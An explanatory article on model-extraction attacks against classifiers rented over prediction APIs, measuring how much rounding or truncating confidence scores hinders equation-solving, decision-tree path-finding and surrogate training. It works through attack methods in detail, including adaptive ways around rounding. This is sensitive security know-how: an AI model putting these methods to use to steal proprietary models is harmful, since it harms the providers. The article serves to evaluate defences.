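# How much rounding or truncating a classifier's confidence scores hinders copying it

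## Confidence scores, model copying and the two restrictions

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The models discussed here are classifiers, programs that sort an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into one of a fixed set of classes. Many companies rent out classifiers over the internet, usually for a fee per query, and keep the model itself secret. A customer sends an input and gets back a class, often with a number for every class giving the model's confidence in it. These numbers are as useful to someone copying the model as they are to honest customers. To hinder copying, a provider can easily send the numbers with fewer decimal places or send only the few highest. Researchers have been measuring since 2016 how much each restriction slows an attacker down or makes the copy worse.

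### From raw scores to a label

A neural-network classifier ends its computation with one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_c$ of the $c$ classes into confidence scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The label is simply the class with the highest score. With four classes and logits of 0, 0.95, 0.77 and 0.95, the exponentials are about 1, 2.59, 2.16 and 2.59, and dividing each by their sum gives the score vector [0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31]. (Classes 2 and 4 tie for first place, so the service needs some rule for ties. Suppose it picks class 2.)

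An attacker can calculate the exact differences between logits from unrounded softmax scores, because $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. The scores don't reveal the logits' absolute values, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. An attacker who gets all the scores at high precision therefore has nearly everything the logits contain. Commercial services used to provide very precise scores. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied them in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, BigML reported scores to 5 decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

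A provider does not have to send all of this. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access, from least to most: the label alone, the label with its score, the top $k$ classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, and the logits.

### Why and how attackers copy a classifier

According to *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the usual procedure is to query the target model repeatedly, collect the pairs of inputs and outputs, and train a surrogate on them. Papers use many different names for the surrogate. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, uses "substitute model" and lists eleven other names, including clone, knockoff and student.

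Tramèr and colleagues give three motives for copying a model. The first is to avoid fees. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so a customer with many inputs to classify could save money by extracting the model and then running the copy for free. The second is evasion, since a spammer with a private copy of a spam filter can test messages against it until one gets through. The third is to recover training data. Attacks that reconstruct training examples tend to work better when the attacker has the model's parameters, and the copy's parameters can be used in place of the original's. Jagielski and colleagues sort such motives into theft, where the attacker wants a good classifier, and reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a faithful replica to prepare a further attack. These two goals require different measures of success.

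The attacks that bear on rounding and truncation work in three ways:

- An equation-solving attack treats each returned score as an equation in the target's unknown parameters and solves the system; a two-class logistic regression on $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough.
- A path-finding attack recovers a decision tree by using the returned label and score as a fingerprint for the leaf that an input reached, then varying one feature at a time to find where the tree branches.
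- Surrogate training uses the target's answers as training targets for a new model, with the whole score vector serving as a soft label where the service provides one.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues ran equation-solving on Amazon's service and path-finding on BigML's. Most of the later literature concerns surrogate training. Rounding should hinder each method differently. It makes the equations inexact in equation-solving, can give two leaves the same fingerprint in path-finding, and slightly blurs the soft labels used in surrogate training.

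### Rounding and top-k truncation, worked through

Rounding means returning each score to a fixed number of decimal places. *ES Attack*, a 2020 paper on extraction without any natural data, gives the example of 0.2474, which becomes 0.25 at two decimals. The number of decimals differs between papers, which matters when comparing them. *ES Attack* uses two as its main setting, while *QUEEN* (2024) and *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which both propose stronger defences, use one.

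Top-k truncation means returning only the $k$ highest-scoring classes, with their scores. According to *StolenEncoder* (2022), researchers first tried it against membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, and later used it against model extraction. There are three common-sense ways to handle the missing classes' scores. The service can set them to zero. It can also rescale the returned scores so that they sum to 1. Or the attacker, on receiving the zeros, can subtract the sum of the returned scores from 1 and divide the remainder equally among the missing classes, as the attacker in *ES Attack* does.

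Label-only access means that the service returns the predicted class without any scores. To train a copy, an attacker writes the label as a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere.

The running example, which Tang and colleagues use to illustrate rounding, looks like this under each treatment:

| Response | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
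| Rounded to one decimal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Top-2, missing classes set to zero | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Top-2, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top-2, remainder shared equally | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Label-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding has turned a two-way tie into a three-way tie by giving class 3, which was clearly behind, the same score as the leaders. A customer who receives only the rounded vector cannot tell which class the model chose. A service can avoid this by sending the label separately. Tang and colleagues report the same accuracy for their target with and without rounding (85.67% on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes), so rounding evidently did not obscure the top class in their tests.

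Top-k truncation without rescaling conceals nothing if it drops only one class, because the scores sum to 1. If the service had returned the top three classes with their true scores of 0.31, 0.26 and 0.31, the attacker could have subtracted their sum from 1 and recovered the missing 0.12 exactly. Rescaling the remaining scores to sum to 1 prevents this, but it preserves their ratios and therefore the differences between the corresponding logits.

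With many classes, rounding can turn every score in a response into zero. If a model spreads its confidence evenly over 256 classes, each score is 1/256, or about 0.0039. This rounds to 0.0 at one decimal and 0.00 at two, so the customer gets a vector of zeros that has no top class and does not sum to 1. At three decimals, each score becomes 0.004. Uneven scores can also all round to zero. At one decimal, this happens whenever every score is below 0.05. The highest of $c$ scores is always at least $1/c$, so it cannot happen with fewer than 20 classes. At two decimals, every score must be below 0.005, so it cannot happen with fewer than 200 classes.

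Rounding may well have produced all-zero responses in practice. Tang and colleagues report the largest distortion that each defence caused, measured as the sum of absolute changes across a score vector. For rounding, it was 1.00 on each of their three targets with 100 or more classes, which is exactly the distortion caused by replacing every score with zero. On the ten-class target, where rounding cannot produce all zeros, it was 0.43.

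The attacker who fills in missing classes is a simple case of an adaptive attacker, one who knows the restriction and changes the attack to allow for it. Tests of defences now standardly assume such an attacker. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, and Tang and colleagues even let the attacker reproduce the provider's perturbation independently. The assumption seems right here too, because anyone can see that a service returns one decimal place or five classes.

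### How good is the copy, and what did it cost?

Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label. Agreement is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target predict the same class; many papers call it fidelity. (The phrase "extraction accuracy" is a trap. Tramèr and colleagues use it for agreement, and Tang and colleagues for surrogate accuracy.)

One surrogate can be more accurate than another but agree with the target less often. Suppose a two-class target gets 80 out of 100 test images right. Surrogate A gets 85 right, made up of 70 of the 80 that the target got right and 15 of the 20 that it got wrong. Both get the remaining 5 of those 20 wrong, and with only two classes they must give the same wrong answer, so A agrees with the target on 70 + 5 = 75 images. Surrogate B repeats all 20 of the target's mistakes and adds 10 of its own, so its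 accuracy is only 70%, but it agrees with the target on 90 images. A is more accurate than both B and the target, but B is the better copy. A thief would want the more accurate surrogate, A. Someone planning to slip inputs past the target would want B, because it repeats the target's mistakes.

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on, and surrogate training often cannot reach 100%. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on the answers of a target that classified small pictures of clothing. Even when they gave the surrogate the same starting weights and order of training data as the target, agreement on test images peaked at 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, it was 65.7%.

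Query cost is the number of queries, or their price, needed to reach a stated quality of copy, and it depends heavily on the attack. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), ordinary training on 4,000 queried images gave a surrogate accuracy of 86.51%. A method that also learned from images the attacker had never sent to the target reached 87.98% with 250 queries, a sixteenth as many, with no change in what the service returned. The attacker in *ES Attack* has no natural images and must synthesise every query, and the paper estimates that copying a model for simple image sets takes about 120 million queries, or $30,000. A claim that some restriction "doubles the query cost" therefore applies only to a particular attack.

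### Label-only access as the yardstick

If the service still names the top class, rounding or truncating the scores cannot leave an attacker worse off than label-only access would, because the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, make this point about a rival defence that alters scores but preserves the top class. *QUEEN* lists label-only both as a defence, in which the service withholds the scores, and as an attack, in which the attacker ignores them. A restriction should therefore be judged by where the surrogate's result falls between the label-only result and the result with full scores.

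Tang and colleagues measured how well an attacker can copy a model using only its top label. On Caltech256, the surrogate reached 72.47% accuracy with no defence and the same accuracy against six of the seven defences tested, including rounding. Its accuracy fell to 67.20% against the other defence, which sometimes returns a wrong label.

The argument depends on the service naming the top class. If the service returns only tied scores, such as [0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3] or a row of zeros, neither the attacker nor paying customers can tell which class ranked first, and few providers would consider that a mild restriction.

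So a restriction has a range to work in, with full scores at one end and label-only access at the other. The share of the gap closed expresses how far along that range it gets:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{full scores} - \text{restricted scores}}{\text{full scores} - \text{label-only}}$$

Suppose a surrogate reaches 80% accuracy with full scores, 74% with rounded scores and 60% with labels only. Rounding has closed (80 − 74)/(80 − 60) = 0.3 of the gap between full scores and labels only. A share of 0 means the restriction had no effect on the surrogate's accuracy, and a share of 1 means it hindered this attacker as much as withholding the scores.

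The ratio misleads when the gap is small. With ten classes, an attacker can get most of the accuracy that full scores would give from labels alone. On CIFAR10, Tang and colleagues' plain attack reached 87.32% accuracy with full scores and 83.51% with labels. Because the gap is only 3.81 points, a chance difference of one point between training runs shifts the ratio by 26 percentage points. The raw accuracies are more informative in such a case, and here they suggest that restricting scores would do little to protect the model.

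It also misleads when the results at the two ends come from different attacks. On Caltech256, the plain attack reached 83.00% with full scores and the 72.47% above with labels only. But an attacker who sees only labels can query several randomly shifted versions of each image and average the answers into a crude soft label, which raised the label-only result to 75.81%. Suppose the attack reached 80% under some restriction. That restriction would close 28% of the gap between full scores and the plain label-only result, but 42% of the gap if the better label-only result were used. Both percentages are correct, but they should not be reported side by side.

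Shares above 1 are a related warning sign. When Tang and colleagues' attacker queried a bird classifier with synthetic images, the surrogate reached 28.48% with full scores, 10.72% with rounded scores and 11.48% with labels only. Rounding therefore removed 1.04 times the gap between full scores and labels only. But the attacker had trained naively on the rounded scores and would have done better to discard them and use only the labels, so rounding was not a better defence than withholding the scores.

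Multiples summarize query counts better than the formula does, because the counts can span orders of magnitude. If an attack needs 100 queries with full scores, 1,000 with rounding and 10,000 with labels only, the formula gives a share of 9%, even though the attack needs ten times as many queries with rounding as with full scores.

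## Rounding against attacks that solve for a model's parameters

Logistic regression is one of the most widely used classifiers and the easiest to copy exactly. It has few parameters, and its confidence scores are a simple function of them, so an attacker with precise scores can calculate the parameters by algebra. How much rounding protects the model depends on how much the rounding error changes the calculated parameters, and on how well the attacker could copy the model from labels alone.

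### Turning scores into equations

A two-class logistic regression multiplies each of the $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and puts the total through the sigmoid function:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $p$ is the score for one class, and the other class gets $1-p$. The total $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$ is the logit. The sigmoid has an inverse, so an attacker who sends $\mathbf{x}$ and receives $p$ can write

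$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The attacker chose $\mathbf{x}$ and can compute the right-hand side, so each query gives a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant. With $d+1$ queries, there are as many equations as unknowns, and they have a single solution if none follows from the others. Randomly chosen numeric inputs almost always meet that condition.

Suppose a target with one feature, $\sigma(2x-1)$, returns 0.268941… at $x=0$ and 0.952574… at $x=2$. An attacker who knows the model has the form $\sigma(wx+\beta)$ can apply the inverse sigmoid to these scores to get −1 and 3. Then $\beta = -1$ and $2w + \beta = 3$, so $w = 2$. After two queries the attacker has the whole model, including the boundary at $x = 0.5$ where the label changes.

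Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on a logistic regression for each two-class data set in their collection. With $d+1$ queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on every test input and on every input they drew uniformly at random. The two models' scores matched to within a billionth. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's price. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training a model on more data doesn't increase the number of queries needed to copy it.

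With $c$ classes, the model has a weight vector and a constant for each class, making $c(d+1)$ unknowns, and it computes its scores with the softmax function. Each query now gives $c$ equations, but they are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for the parameters that minimise a loss, a measure of how far the surrogate's scores are from the returned ones. People ordinarily train such models the same way, but with true labels in place of the target's scores. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has only one minimum, so the search cannot end at a wrong one. One query per unknown was enough for perfect agreement on all their multiclass data sets, with an average of 260 queries and a maximum of 650. For a five-class model of census data with 530 unknowns, half as many queries (265) still gave 99.96% agreement on test inputs.

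(For a softmax model with full scores, an attacker could in principle do better still. The log-ratios $\ln(p_i/p_j)$, being differences between logits, are linear in the parameters, so $d+1$ queries are again enough. But the trick relies on the smallest scores being accurate, and those are the ones that rounding damages most.)

The same search works on small neural networks, but less reliably, because their loss can have several minima. Tramèr and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. On the census data, such a network has 2,225 unknowns. With half as many queries as unknowns, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of uniformly random ones. With twice as many queries as unknowns, it agreed on 99.89% and 99.82%. Across all the multiclass data sets, the attack reached over 99.9% agreement with 5,410 queries on average. Reaching 100%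 on the tested inputs took ten times as many.

### The attack on Amazon's service

In 2016 Amazon let customers train logistic regressions and query them, but not download them. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own account and attacked them using only the query interface. Their simplest target classified handwritten digits from 64 features into ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. They sent 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07, and the resulting copy agreed with the target on every input they tested.

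For that target, Tramèr and colleagues had switched off a default setting that made the attack harder. With it on, Amazon split each numeric feature into bins with equal numbers of training records and learned a separate weight for each bin. An attacker who doesn't know the bin edges cannot write down the equations. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by varying one feature at a time and searching for the values at which the score changed, then solved for the weights as before. Amazon accepted incomplete inputs and set everything to do with a missing feature to zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with one unknown. For a model predicting income from census data, finding the bins and solving for the weights took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The surrogate again agreed with the target on every tested input.

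Amazon returned scores to 16 significant digits, so any change in the score was visible and bin edges were easy to find. Rounding would hide some of these changes. If two neighbouring bins have weights that differ by $\Delta$, crossing the edge between them changes the score $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is at most about $\Delta/4$. At two decimals, a change smaller than 0.01 may not show, so the attacker could miss an edge between bins whose weights differ by less than 0.04. Missing such an edge does little harm to the surrogate, though, because the weights on either side are nearly the same.

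### How rounding error reaches the parameters

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives a formal guarantee for equation-solving on linear regression, which returns the total without a sigmoid. If the outputs are exact, $d+1$ queries are certain to recover the model with zero error.

Suppose the service in the example above rounds to two decimals. The attacker receives 0.27 at $x=0$ and 0.95 at $x=2$. The inverse sigmoid gives −0.995 and 2.944, so the calculated constant is −0.995 and the calculated weight is (2.944 + 0.995)/2 = 1.970. The boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.505, and the surrogate mislabels only the inputs between those two values.

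When the service rounds to one decimal, it returns 0.3 and 1.0. The second equation becomes $2w + \beta = \ln(1/0)$, which has no finite solution. The attacker can tell only that the true score was at least 0.95, so the logit was at least 2.944. Together with the range of scores that round to 0.3, this puts the boundary between 0 and 0.543.

The two scores suffered very differently from rounding, and calculus explains why. The slope of the inverse sigmoid is

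$$\frac{d}{dp}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

so a small rounding error $\delta$ in the score becomes an error of roughly $\delta/(p(1-p))$ in the logit. The denominator is largest at $p=0.5$, where the logit error is four times $\delta$. At $p=0.99$ it is about a hundred times $\delta$. Rounding to $k$ decimals changes a score by at most half a unit in the last place, which gives these approximate upper limits on the logit error:

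| True score | 1 decimal | 2 decimals | 3 decimals | 4 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 | no finite value | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | no finite value | no finite value | 0.5 | 0.05 |

An attacker should therefore prefer inputs with mid-range scores. In the example, querying $x=1$ instead of $x=2$ gives a true score of 0.731. At two decimals, the calculated weight improves from 1.970 to 1.989. At one decimal, the attack now works: the scores 0.3 and 0.7 give a weight of 1.69, a constant of −0.85 and a boundary at exactly 0.5. The boundary is exact only because the two rounding errors happen to cancel. The example also shows that a surrogate can have quite inaccurate parameters and still give all the right labels, because multiplying the weight and the constant by the same positive number doesn't move the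 boundary.

Preferring inputs with mid-range scores helps an attacker only up to a point. The attacker calculates the weight by dividing the difference between two logits by the distance between their inputs, so inputs that are too close together magnify the error again. With many features, the error also grows when the queried inputs are nearly linear combinations of one another. The attacker also has to use some queries to find inputs with mid-range scores.

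Extra queries also help the attacker, because fitting the parameters to more equations than unknowns averages out much of the error. Rounding errors at different inputs behave roughly like independent random errors, so the error in the parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Dropping one decimal place makes each rounding error ten times larger, and averaging alone would need about a hundred times as many queries to make up for that. The queries must use different inputs, because a service that rounds always gives the same answer to the same input. Random noise is weaker in this respect, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes an attack that got past noise-based defences partly by sending duplicate queries.

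Minimising a loss also deals with the scores of exactly 0 or 1 that ruin the algebra. For two classes, the minimum of the logistic loss (without a penalty) satisfies

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+\beta) - \tilde p_i\big)\,\mathbf{x}_i = 0,$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is the rounded score for input $\mathbf{x}_i$, along with the same condition without the final $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the constant. The fit compares scores with scores, so a rounded score of 1.0 enters with an error of at most 0.05, even though its logit is infinite. Suppose the attacker in the example queries $x = 0$, 1 and 2 and gets the one-decimal scores 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The loss is smallest at a weight of 2.19 and a constant of −1.01, which puts the boundary at 0.46. That is a mediocre copy, but it came from three queries at the coarsest rounding anyone is likely to use.

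An adaptive attacker can do better than averaging. A score rounded to two decimals switches from 0.50 to 0.51 where the true score is 0.505. By repeatedly halving the distance between an input that returns 0.50 and one that returns 0.51, the attacker can find a point where the true score is almost exactly 0.505 and the logit is therefore almost exactly 0.02. Ten halvings leave an error in the logit of about 0.00004, which is smaller than the error from rounding scores to four decimals. At about ten queries per unknown, this would raise the average for the two-class models from 41 queries to a little over 400, plus the queries needed to find the starting points. The method requires features that the attacker can vary smoothly, so it does not work directly on models whose inputs are all categories. For exact weight recovery in deep networks, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding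 Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding a small network's raw output to steps of about 0.0000000005 stopped the original attack, but an adapted attack usually succeeded until the steps reached about 0.00003.

### The 2016 rounding test

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attack on the softmax models with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Four or five decimals had no effect on its success, so the five that BigML returned gave no protection against it. Two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the best attack using labels alone. The measure was average disagreement on test inputs, which the paper gives as a graph, and the results on uniformly random inputs were similar. (Rounding did more harm to the same paper's attack on some decision trees.)

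Given the table above, the result for four decimals is unsurprising, because an error of 0.0002 in a logit can change the label only when the two leading classes are almost tied. Even an error of 0.02, the most that two-decimal rounding causes for scores near 0.5, can change the label only for inputs that a two-class target scores between 0.495 and 0.505. Solving for many parameters at once can magnify these errors, but few test inputs lie so close to a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues noticed in their label-only experiments that test inputs tended to be further from the boundaries than random inputs.

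It isn't entirely clear whether the experiments rounded scores to decimal places or to significant digits. The paper's text refers to decimal places, but the graph's caption uses significant digits, and the difference is large for small scores. Suppose a three-class model returns [0.9534, 0.0433, 0.0033]. Rounding to two decimal places gives [0.95, 0.04, 0.00], and the attacker loses the third class's logit. Rounding to two significant digits gives [0.95, 0.043, 0.0033], and the log-ratio of the first and third scores is 5.662, against a true value of 5.666. Decimal places seem more likely, because the text refers to rounding to "a fixed decimal place" and compares the settings with BigML's five decimals. If the experiments used significant digits, rounding to two decimal places would hinder the attack more than the graph indicates.

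The test is also a limited guide to choosing a setting because it didn't try rounding to fewer than two decimals. Its results are averaged over models with three to ten classes, and rounding should matter more when there are many classes and most of the scores are small. Tramèr and colleagues also don't describe adapting the attack to rounding, for example by choosing inputs with mid-range scores or searching for the points where the rounded score changes. Rounding would presumably have hindered an adaptive attack less.

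### What the same copies cost with labels alone

A linear classifier is vulnerable even if the service returns no scores. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published an attack on two-class linear models in 2005. It searches along lines through the input space for points where the label changes. At each such point $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$ is almost zero, which again gives a linear equation in the parameters. Enough of these equations determine the boundary, but not the scale of the parameters, because doubling all of them changes no label. A surrogate made this way can therefore reproduce the target's labels but not its confidence scores.

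Tramèr and colleagues compared the Lowd-Meek attack with several ways of training a surrogate on labels. The best of these was adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on random inputs labeled by the target, picks new inputs near the surrogate's boundary, where it is least certain, has the target label those, and retrains. For two-class logistic regression, this reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. The Lowd-Meek attack needed about 2,050, but was more accurate than adaptive retraining with budgets that large. The Lowd-Meek attack also fails when the service itself converts categories into 0/1 features, because the attacker can no longer move smoothly through the space in which the model is linear. Adaptive retraining did about as well with this conversion as without it.

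Lowd-Meek does not work with more than two classes. Adaptive retraining does, but for softmax models it took 26,000 queries on average, and 65,000 for the largest, to get above 99.9% agreement. For the small neural networks, choosing inputs near the boundary gave little benefit over choosing them at random. The table shows average query counts, priced at the $0.0001 that Amazon charged per prediction:

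| Target | With full scores | With labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, under $0.01 (100% agreement) | 827 queries, $0.08 (over 99%), or 2,050, $0.21, with Lowd-Meek | 20 or 50 times |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, $0.03 (100%) | 26,000 queries, $2.60 (over 99.9%) | 100 times |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, $0.54 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 queries, $10.82 (99.16%) | 20 times, for a worse copy |

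These increases are the most that rounding could achieve while the service still names the top class. Rounding to two or three decimals achieved only part of the increase for softmax models. Even withholding the scores entirely adds less than three dollars to the cost of copying a softmax model if the provider charges Amazon's old price and does not limit the number of queries.

Support vector machines, another common type of classifier, normally return only a label, so they have no confidence scores to round. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kind with curved boundaries, and their copies reached over 99% agreement with the originals using 2,050 queries on average.

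### Later tests on linear and tabular models

The 2025 survey still describes equation-solving as effective against logistic regression and support vector machines. There is little later evidence on rounding for these models, and most of it is indirect.

The closest test to a repeat of the 2016 one used a model that predicts a number instead of a class. *BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) proposed a defence that serves customers a deliberately altered model, and compared it with rounding. The target model used 11 chemical measurements to predict the quality of white wines on a scale from 3 to 9. An attacker trained a surrogate on 300 answers, which the service rounded from 16 decimals to whole numbers. Over 50 repetitions, rounding had almost the same effect as no defence.

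This rounding was coarse, since an error of up to 0.5 on a scale six points wide is proportionally larger than the error from rounding a confidence score to one decimal. But the test made any effect of rounding hard to detect. There was no sigmoid to magnify the errors, and the surrogate was a smooth fit to all 300 answers, which averages the errors. Mori and colleagues also judged the surrogate by its squared error on test wines. In a related experiment they reported the target's own squared error as 1.377, while rounding to whole numbers typically adds only about 0.08 to the squared error of a single answer. The experiment therefore shows that rounding did not make the surrogate noticeably worse at judging wine, but not how faithfully the surrogate copied the target.

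*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) reports a much larger effect, but for a different kind of theft. The attacker starts from the model's parameters and solves for the strength of the penalty on large weights used in training. The defence rounds the parameters, not the scores. On one data set, rounding them to one decimal place multiplied the attacker's relative error by $10^5$ for logistic regression, and by between $10^2$ and $10^6$ for two kinds of support vector machine. Such multiples can overstate the protection, because attacks that solve equations start from tiny errors. For example, Tramèr and colleagues' surrogates of two-class models had score errors below $10^{-9}$, which would still be under 0.0001 after growing a hundred thousand times.

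Several recent attacks on tabular models hardly use the scores. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, attacked services that explain each prediction by listing the features that mattered most. Their attack uses the explanations to choose its next queries and trains the surrogate on labels. They argue that rounding the scores would therefore not affect it, which must be right, though they did not test this.

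Oksuz and colleagues also report that their attack needs fewer queries than equation-solving: 100 against 644 for a logistic regression on the Iris flower data, and 1,000 against 1,485 on census incomes. But the equation-solving figures come from the attack on Amazon and include the search for bin edges. Without binning, equation-solving needs one query per unknown, which makes 15 for the Iris model, with three classes and four features, and 109 for the census model, with 108 features after encoding. For a model of breast-cancer data, they guess that equation-solving would take between 644 and 1,485 queries, but with 30 features and two classes it would take 31. On all three, an attacker with precise scores would need between a third and a ninth as many queries as they did, so a provider still has reason to care about the precision of scores.

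*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker does not need the explanations either. Its attack spreads queries more widely and looks for the boundary by searching between inputs with different labels. The service returns full scores, but the attack uses them only to decide whether to keep some early queries, based on whether the top score exceeds 0.8. This affects at most 15 out of 1,000 queries. Rounding to one decimal could change only a few of those decisions.

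With 1,000 queries, their surrogates of logistic regressions reached 91.6% agreement on a data set of 17 crops and 86.1% on one of handwritten digits. Those models have 136 and 170 unknowns, so if one query per unknown is enough for them, as it was for the models tested in 2016, full scores would have allowed perfect copies with less than a fifth as many queries. Attacks of this kind are immune to rounding because they don't use most of the information in precise scores.

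## Rounding against attacks that trace decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether an applicant's income is above 40. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the tree's prediction. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same label and score, however close it lies to a threshold, so the score doesn't show where the thresholds are, and equations don't help an attacker find them. But the attacker can use the score to tell one leaf from another, which is enough to copy many trees exactly.

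A leaf's score depends on how many training records reached it and how many of those had the label it predicts. Different leaves usually have different scores, and BigML reports scores to five decimals, so even small differences are visible. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used the label and score together as the leaf's identifier. If changing one feature of an input changes the identifier, the input has moved to another leaf, so the tree must test that feature somewhere.

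### Tracing the splits

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their path-finding attack on a small tree with two features, a size from 0 to 100 and a color. The attacker knows the features and their ranges, and starts with an arbitrary input, here a red item of size 50. If this input reaches leaf 2, the attacker wants to know which other inputs reach leaf 2 and where the remaining leaves are.

The attacker tests size first, keeping the color red. Sizes 0 and 100 reach leaves 1 and 5, so there is a threshold on each side of 50. The attacker finds them by binary search. Size 25 reaches leaf 1, so the lower threshold is between 25 and 50. Size 37.5 also reaches leaf 1, but 43.75 reaches leaf 2, and further halving narrows the range around 40. The same search above 50 finds a threshold at 60. The attacker chooses the precision in advance. At the experiments' precision of 0.001, finding one threshold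 in a range of 100 takes about 17 queries.

The attacker keeps the size at 50 and tries every other color. Blue and green each lead to a new leaf, while yellow and orange share one. Leaf 2 therefore contains exactly the red items with sizes above 40 and up to 60.

These searches also produce an input for each newly discovered leaf. The attacker queues those inputs and repeats the procedure for each, skipping leaves already visited. When the queue is empty, the attacker has a list of leaves with their labels and conditions, which works as a surrogate for the tree.

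If every leaf has its own identifier and no interval is narrower than the search precision, the attack always finds the whole tree. Suppose it missed a leaf. Of the leaves it found, take the one whose path shares the most with the missed leaf's path. While visiting that leaf, the attacker varied the feature on which the two paths separate, so it must have found a leaf on the other side of that split. But that leaf shares even more of the missed leaf's path, which contradicts the choice. The proof fails if two leaves share an identifier, because the attacker may then cross a threshold without noticing.

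(The surrogate can be exact in its predictions without having the same structure. Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *BarkBeetle*, point out that if a path tests whether a feature is below 9, then below 6, then above 3, path-finding recovers the range from 3 to 6 and misses the test at 9.)

### Queries with missing features

BigML also accepted incomplete queries, in which the customer left some features blank. When an input reached a test on a blank feature, the tree stopped there and returned a label and score for that internal node. An attacker could therefore identify the internal nodes as well as the leaves.

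Tramèr and colleagues used this in a top-down variant of the attack. The attacker first sends a query with every feature blank, which returns the root's identifier, and then fills in one feature at a time. Only the feature that the root tests can change the returned identifier. After finding that feature's threshold or categories, the attacker repeats the procedure on the nodes below.

BigML's responses also listed the features that were in the query or that the tree had tested along the path. If the list included a feature that the attacker had left blank, the tree had stopped at that feature. Rounding the scores does not hide this list.

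### Eight public trees and a live attack

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight trees that BigML users had made public and attacked them locally, discarding any information that the online service would have withheld. Six were classification trees, which predicted, for example, whether an email was spam or how a person likes steak cooked. The other two were regression trees, which predict numbers, in this case medical charges and the price of bitcoin. The percentages below are the share of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the original tree.

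| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete queries only | With incomplete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 100%, 101,057 queries | 100%, 29,609 queries |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45%, 3,652 | 100%, 4,013 |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 99.98%, 7,434 | 100%, 2,752 |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 99.13%, 12,888 | 99.81%, 4,081 |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20%, 42,324 | 99.70%, 21,808 |
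| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 100%, 1,722 | 100%, 1,150 |
| Medical Cover (regression) | 49 | 49 | 100%, 5,966 | 100%, 1,788 |
| Bitcoin Price (regression) | 155 | 155 | 100%, 31,956 | 100%, 7,390 |

Both variants copied every tree whose leaves all had distinct identifiers. Shared identifiers hindered copying most when the attacker could send only complete queries. On the Steak Survey tree, the complete-query attack used few queries because it stopped after visiting only a fraction of the leaves. The Email Spam surrogate agreed with its target on 100% of uniformly random inputs but on only 87.20% of test emails. This is presumably because the branches it missed handle combinations of words that occur in real emails but almost never in random inputs.

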